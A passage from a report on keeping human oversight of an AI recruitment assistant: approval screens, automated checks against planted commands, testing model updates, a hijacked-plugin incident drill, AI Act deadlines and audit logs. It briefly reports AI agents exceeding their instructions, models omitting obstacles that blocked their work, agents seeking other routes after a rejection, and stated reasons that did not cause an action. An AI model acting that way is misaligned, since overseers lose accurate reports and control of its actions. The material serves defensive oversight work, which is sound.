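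Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain. The adjusted improvement between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Half the requests were malicious, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. Recruiters who see one malicious request a fortnight would probably do worse.

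At 33 seconds each, 60 actions take about 33 minutes, so the retailer has time to use the better screen for its riskiest actions. Using it for all 1,200 would take 11 hours.

Information has to be easy to check as well as available. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify independently, and explanations from the AI don't consistently help. This is a reason to show the recruiter the original CV and cover letter beside the score. The retailer could also hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a first opinion. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this, but their participants treated the groups equally when they had no recommendation.

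#### Trained staff

The AI Act requires competent supervisors, and there is some evidence that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing realistic tasks, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, any bias was much weaker. Very experienced radiologists also lost less accuracy than beginners.

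They still lost almost half of it, and the evidence from recruitment is less encouraging. Wilson and colleagues found that previous experience with hiring or AI made no difference to how people responded to biased advice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters with high-quality AI performed worse than inexperienced ones. High-quality AI may therefore make its most experienced supervisors less attentive.

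Telling people about automation bias is a weak remedy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and the Act requires only that supervisors be able to remain aware of it. A more active exercise may help more than a warning. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations before screening CVs led people to select 13% more candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes. That gain is useful but small, given that people followed the AI's bias up to 90% of the time.

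#### Automated checks beneath the human

The largest improvements come from software that blocks actions before a person sees them. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. Hossain and colleagues tested a different check with two small models. It reduced unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. With the check in place, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

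People added very little to the automated check in Anthropic's test. They rejected only six commands that it had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. People caught about 5% of the commands that the software missed but 15% of those it caught, which suggests that the same commands were difficult for both. A reviewer adds little protection if they read the same text as the software but less carefully.

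The software has serious weaknesses of its own. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude Code had exceeded its instructions. In the missed cases, it had usually detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, criticises commercial agents for offering only AI guardrails, which users can't always control, as an alternative to constant permission requests. For the retailer, such a check would also be one more component from an outside supplier, with its own updates and faults.

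The response to a software alert matters as much as the software's accuracy. In Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions for one group of participants and referred all seven excessive ones to them, but they approved 46% of these. The retailer should therefore let software block whatever its rules clearly forbid, and send people only the cases that the rules don't settle. Hossain and colleagues suggest much the same division.

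#### Testing the reviewers

Green's criticism largely holds when a person approves a stream of requests with little information, but it is weaker when the arrangement includes technical bans, automated blocking and a short queue of well-documented decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025) offers some support for putting design first. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, a fairer AI reduced gender bias even though its overseers didn't favour its advice.

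The retailer can also collect evidence that its oversight works, as Green asked government agencies to do. In its checklist, the EDPS recommends regularly introducing artificial anomalies, where this won't affect real people, and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond. The retailer might add 30 invented applications with known faults to the recruiters' queue over a month. If recruiters catch 21, their measured rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 86%. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish their rate from Anthropic's 13.6%.

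If the result is poor, the retailer can reduce the workload before blaming anyone. The checklist suggests a maximum quota for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work. It also recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The second recruiter shouldn't see the first one's answer, so that the two reviews stay independent.

### What an approval screen must show

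A recruiter who approves an email needs to know what the approval will do. This is harder when the model, the orchestration layer and the plugin come from different companies, because the screen may only repeat what one of them reports. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its automated check so that they can't lead to a bad decision. Human reviewers need similar protection, so the facts on the screen should come from the software's records, and any explanation by the model should be clearly separate.

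For the recruitment assistant, the screen might look like this:

| What it shows | Example | Where the fact comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The actual action | Send one email, no attachment | The exact request that the software will carry out |
| Its target | One address, which matches the application form | Applicant database |
| The data leaving | Full text of the email, with the files it draws on | Record of what the model read |
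| The component that asked | Email-writing agent, using email plugin 2.4.0 | Orchestration log and inventory |
| The retailer's rule | "Send candidates only their own information" | Written policy, word for word |
| Anything unknown | No source for one sentence from the enrichment plugin | The gap in the record |

If the email to one candidate drew on another candidate's file, the row on data would show it. Naming the component, rather than just "the assistant", helps the recruiter decide how far to trust the request to send the email and whom to call about it.

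The recruiter also needs more choices than approving or rejecting an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that let people edit an action before approving it. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and ruling out the whole approach, since an agent may otherwise try another way to get the same result. If anything changes after approval, such as the recipient, the software should request approval again.

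Even a good screen won't help people catch every violation. When a violation depended on several linked steps, Hossain and colleagues' best design did no better than the plain log. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with each. The screen also can't show what a plugin does after it receives the request, such as sending a hidden copy, so an administrator still has to check the mail logs.

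Missing records are likely to be the retailer's main difficulty. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record of the agent's actions, their software detected only 64% of violations spread over several steps, down from 86%. The share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, to 77%, because the software blocked anything it couldn't assess. The retailer's records are split among suppliers, so its screen would often have to show "unknown". If the unknown item is the data being sent out, the recruiter should reject the email and write to the candidate directly.

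## Keeping oversight working through updates, outages and incidents

The retailer approves its recruitment assistant with a particular model, system prompt and set of plugins. If a supplier later changes any of these, the approval lapses in practice, because the test results describe a version that is no longer in use. The recruiters' experience also goes out of date, because nobody has yet learned what the new model gets wrong. After six months with the old model, they may have learned that it drops explanations for career gaps, so they open the cover letter whenever they see a gap.

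The vendor's legal assessment may still be valid after the same change, since an update the vendor planned for isn't normally a substantial modification. The retailer therefore needs its own rule for when approval ends. It could record the exact version of every component it approves, and end the approval as soon as a version or permission changes or the daily test CVs get clearly different scores. Approval could also expire after six months, in case a change goes unnoticed.

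### Testing an update before relying on it

Hosted models can change a lot while keeping the same name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. It also cites Anthropic's report on three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors in up to 16% of requests. At the retailer, 16% would be 64 applications a day.

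A paper from April 2026 proposes that an organisation should inspect each model update before adopting it. The organisation first writes "production contracts", measurable rules for how the model must behave in this product, not agreements with a supplier. It then sorts its test prompts into categories by risk, runs each prompt several times, and records the model's name and the time. A "compatibility gate" compares each category's results with that category's threshold. If any category falls short, someone has to review the update, fix the problem (perhaps by changing the prompt or switching to a fallback) and test again.

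The paper's example is an assistant that writes software. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may contain a security violation. Separate thresholds matter because a newer model can be better on average but worse at a particular task, which earlier researchers called a "negative flip".

Chishti and colleagues tested the idea by giving 25 prompts to seven Claude models and running each prompt three to five times. Code for authentication and database queries stayed fairly stable, but structured output varied a lot. Sonnet 4 produced JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data, and some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. An overall correctness score would have hidden much of this variation.

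These results are weak evidence about silent updates, because most of the differences were between models with different names. In the only result that bears directly on a silent change, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect a change in infrastructure, but they also saw identical prompts pass on one run and fail on another, so the failure may have been chance. They worked by hand through a web interface and chose their thresholds by intuition. The case for separate categories doesn't really depend on these results, because an average can hide a decline in one category.

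Suppose the retailer's vendor announces a new model and allows a week to test it. The retailer runs 200 invented applications through the current and new models. Two recruiters have already agreed on the right result for each application.

| Risk category | Old model correct | New model correct | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary applications | 102 of 120 (85%) | 114 of 120 (95%) | 80% |
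| Unusual CV formats | 24 of 30 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 75% |
| Career gaps explained in the letter | 28 of 30 (93%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 90% |
| Hidden instructions in the CV | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 100% |
| All applications | 174 of 200 (87%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) | None |

The new model mishandles six of the 30 applications that explain a career gap, up from two, and fails that threshold. A manager who saw only the last row would miss this and accept the update. But 30 is a small sample, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 24 or fewer right about 7% of the time. The retailer should therefore write another 30 such applications before drawing a firm conclusion. Rerunning the same 30 would show only how much the model varies from run to run.

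If the second batch confirms the drop, it is probably still best to accept the update, but to leave applications that explain a career gap unscored and have recruiters assess them. Suppose 40 of the 400 daily applications explain a career gap. The new model would make about five more mistakes a day on those and about 36 fewer on the other 360. The extra mistakes would fall on people who had been ill or had cared for a relative, which could expose the retailer to a discrimination claim. At five minutes each, assessing the 40 applications would take recruiters three hours and 20 minutes a day.

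A gate can keep out a new version only while the old one remains available. If the model company changes the model without notice, the retailer can test it only after the change, and a failed test is a reason to stop relying on the scores. The retailer should also send the results to the vendor for the vendor's own monitoring. Article 72 of the AI Act (Osborne Clarke's copy) requires that monitoring to cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

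### Model changes, routing and withdrawals in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the updated models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

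For a supervisor, this may matter more than a small change in accuracy. If the assistant can't open a candidate's cover letter and scores the CV anyway, the recruiter needs to know. OpenAI reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, but a vendor that builds its own product on the model can't assume that the model comes with those instructions. The retailer should therefore retest the assistant after such an update. The tests should include applications with an unreadable attachment, and the assistant should pass only if its summary mentions the problem.

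The model that answers may not be the one the vendor chose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Most CVs would presumably not trigger such safeguards, but an applicant for an IT security job might describe years of breaking into systems for clients, which could plausibly trigger a safeguard against hacking. The applicant would then get a score from a different model than the other candidates for the same job.

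A model's name may not show which version is in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, explains that ChatGPT had moved to new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the previous ones, so OpenAI had to distinguish them by month of release. For each request, the retailer's log should record which model answered and the most exact version the supplier reports, or "unknown" if it reports none.

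A model can also become unavailable. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). A vendor outside that group couldn't have used it as a replacement.

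The withdrawal lasted 19 days, during which the retailer would receive 7,600 applications. Two recruiters who each read 96 a day would have a backlog of nearly 4,000 by the end. The retailer could ask its vendor to keep a second model ready, preferably an older one or one from another company, and run the same 200 test applications on it every few months. Switching to an untested fallback would be another unapproved update, made in a hurry.

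The retailer also needs a manual fallback in case the vendor itself is unavailable. If recruiters already read every application before deciding, an outage takes away only the scores, summaries and automatic emails. If the retailer can't hire anyone without the assistant, its recruiters probably weren't making many of the decisions themselves before the outage.

### A hijacked plugin, hour by hour

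Suppose an attacker has taken over the retailer's email plugin. At 09:00 on Monday, the plugin starts sending a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The assistant sends one email a minute, so all 400 of Monday's emails have gone out by 15:40, and Tuesday's begin at 09:00.

| Time | Step | What the retailer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 09:15 | Detect | An administrator checks the mail logs and finds the same unfamiliar address on every email since Monday morning |
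| 09:25 | Cut access | The administrator withdraws the plugin's access at the email service, then replaces every other key the plugin could read |
| 09:35 | Preserve logs | IT staff copy the logs to storage that the assistant can't alter; the vendor saves the running plugin and asks its suppliers to stop deleting records |
| 10:30 | Find affected applicants | IT staff list the 425 recipients and check what each email contained |
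| 11:00 | Suspend | A manager stops scoring as well, and recruiters work from the original applications |
| 11:30 | Notify | The privacy officer starts the data protection notice, due by Friday at 09:15, and decides whether to tell candidates |
| Thursday | Resume | Scoring restarts after tests; email restarts last |

Cutting access comes before preserving the logs because the leak exposes another candidate every minute. Withdrawing access at the email service stops the leak and leaves the plugin's code intact for investigators to examine. Uninstalling the plugin would also stop the leak, but could destroy the best evidence.

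The figure of 425 is a minimum. If the plugin could also read the applicant database, the attacker may have copied files that don't appear in the mail logs. The retailer has to check the plugin's read permissions and the database's access log. Until it can rule out a wider theft, it should treat everyone whose file the plugin could open as possibly affected.

A more cautious manager would suspend the whole assistant at 09:25. This seems better when the retailer has a working manual process, since the retailer then loses only an hour and a half of scoring. Waiting until 11:00 makes sense only if the administrator is fairly sure that the fault is in one plugin.

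The clean version of the plugin is a new version, so the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Before email resumes, somebody should compare the installed code with the version the vendor reviewed, send 20 test emails to the retailer's own mailboxes, and check the mail logs for extra recipients. The person who authorises the restart shouldn't also be responsible for clearing the backlog.

### Deadlines under the AI Act

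Article 26(5) sets the retailer's deadlines, and Article 73 sets the vendor's.

| Event | Who must act | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use may present a risk | Deployer informs the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspends use | Without undue delay |
| Serious incident | Deployer informs the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| Serious incident, general rule | Provider reports to the authority | Immediately once it establishes a likely causal link; 15 days at most |
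| Death | Provider reports to the authority | Immediately once it suspects a causal link; 10 days at most |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider reports to the authority | Immediately; 2 days at most |

The European Commission published draft guidance on these rules in September 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), "immediately" in the draft means within 24 hours for the deployer. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) by Freshfields, another law firm. The retailer could therefore have to report on a system it didn't build, though Article 73 allows the first report to be incomplete.

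It is uncertain whether the plugin's leak would be a serious incident. Data protection is a fundamental right, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would count only breaches that significantly interfere with such rights "on a large scale", and it sets no numerical threshold. One of its clear examples of a breach that counts is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. If the employer considers only candidates who passed the AI's first check, the draft treats the system as an indirect cause of the harm, so a recruiter's later involvement doesn't remove the duty to report.

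A provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. This could conflict with the need to stop a leak quickly. However, the rule requires notice rather than permission, so the vendor can save a copy of the plugin, inform the authority and then replace it. The retailer should be equally careful, since it may inherit the vendor's duties.

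None of these deadlines binds the retailer or its vendor yet. Article 26(5) applies to recruitment from 2 December 2027. The July amendments didn't postpone Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify recruitment systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. On the best reading, Article 73 is formally in force but doesn't yet apply to recruitment systems.

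The Commission may still change the details. The final guidance hadn't appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum updated *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* after the July amendments. Several member states also hadn't appointed all their authorities, so the retailer should find out whom to contact well before it has anything to report.

Other companies may have their own deadlines for the same event. Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have two, five, 10 or 15 days to report to the AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office also receives reports from providers it supervises exclusively, Orrick notes. The retailer doesn't have to handle those reports, but its suppliers will need its times and version numbers, so one shared timeline would save a lot of work.

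### What a log has to contain

An ordinary log might show that the assistant sent an email at 10:04. It may not show whether the email came from the hiring policy, a misleading CV or a faulty plugin. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, published in May, identify six questions that an investigator must be able to answer. Applied to the recruitment assistant, they require roughly these records:

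| Question | What the log must contain |
| --- | --- |
| Where did the problem enter? | The source of every text the model read, including plugin output and stored memory |
| How did it develop? | What each agent received and what it passed on |
| Did it persist? | Everything the assistant saved to memory or later read from it |
| Did it spread to other agents? | Every handover, with the application's reference number |
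| Why did the action happen? | The exact request, the permission used, any human approval and the model's stated reason |
| What was the actual effect? | The outside service's own record, such as the recipients in the mail log |

Every entry also needs a time, the component's name and its exact version. Without the version, an investigator can trace an email to the email plugin but can't tell whether the approved version or the hijacked one sent it.

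Agent-BOM extends the bill of materials to cover what an agent does while running. It links a fixed inventory of models, prompts, tools and memory to a record of each run. An investigator starts at a suspicious point, traces backwards to its source and forwards to its effects, and then checks details such as permissions and approvals along the way.

The researchers compared their design with nine existing kinds of record. They judged that bills of materials partly help with only the first of the six questions, and that ordinary logs partly help with three. They gave their own design full marks on all six, but this result carries less weight because they also chose the questions. They then tested the design on four attack scenarios in OpenClaw, an environment for running agents, and could reconstruct the chain of events in each. The list of questions is useful even to a retailer that doesn't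 adopt the design.

The hijacked plugin is fairly easy to trace. The orchestration log shows a request to email one recipient, but the mail log shows two. The email plugin must have added the second address, because nothing else operates between the orchestration layer and the email service. The version field shows that the plugin changed on Monday morning.

A wrong rejection takes more work to trace. Suppose the email refers to a dismissal that never happened. The investigator checks what the email-writing agent received and finds the claim in the summary, then finds it in the enrichment plugin's text but not in the CV. If the log kept only the final summary, the investigator couldn't trace the claim any further, and the summarising agent would look responsible.

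The log should record events as they happen, not depend on the model's later summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that when a model compresses a long session to save space, it can leave out details such as why a fix failed. Investigators often need these details. The model's stated reasons are also worth keeping, but only as clues, because a model can give a plausible reason that didn't cause its action.

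### Rehearsing a stop

The retailer can't know whether its stop procedure works until someone uses it. A rehearsal should use the live system, with invented applications mixed into the queue, because a separate test system may have different permissions. The retailer should tell the vendor that a rehearsal may happen that week, without telling the recruiter on duty the hour.

1. An organiser plants a visible fault, such as test emails that name the wrong job, and starts a timer.
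2. The recruiter notices the fault, presses "stop" and calls the named contact.
3. The organiser counts the emails that leave after the button is pressed and lists the half-finished applications.
4. An administrator repeats the stop by withdrawing the assistant's access at the email service, without help from the vendor.
5. Recruiters process applications by hand for half a day.
6. Somebody authorises the restart, and IT staff check that no candidate gets two emails or none.

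Suppose the recruiter takes eight minutes to notice the fault and one minute to press the stop button, but 23 emails still go out afterwards. The organiser finds that the assistant had already passed them to the email service, where the button has no effect. Reading the procedure would not have revealed this. The retailer can fix it by keeping the email queue in its own system.

Later rehearsals should be harder. The organiser might hold one on a Saturday, when the usual administrator is away, or assume that the vendor doesn't answer. Two rehearsals a year seem reasonable for the retailer, plus a short test whenever the orchestration layer or the email connection changes.

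### Signs that oversight exists only on paper

Most of the warning signs are in records that the retailer already has:

- The approval record lists a model version that the assistant stopped using months ago.
- No update has ever failed a test. Perhaps every update was good, but the thresholds may be so low that nothing could fail.
- Recruiters approve applications faster than anyone could read them, or haven't changed a score in six months.
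- The only person who can withdraw the assistant's access is on holiday, and the deputy's password doesn't work.
- Alerts go to a shared mailbox, and nobody has opened the last 40.
- Managers treat each use of the stop button as a failure by the recruiter who pressed it.
- Candidates or suppliers discover every serious problem before the retailer's own staff do.

Any one of these signs alone may have an innocent explanation, particularly in a small team. A manager can easily check by picking one rejection from last month and asking for the model version, the documents the assistant read and the name of the person who decided. If nobody can provide these within a day or two, the retailer should suspend automatic rejections until somebody can.
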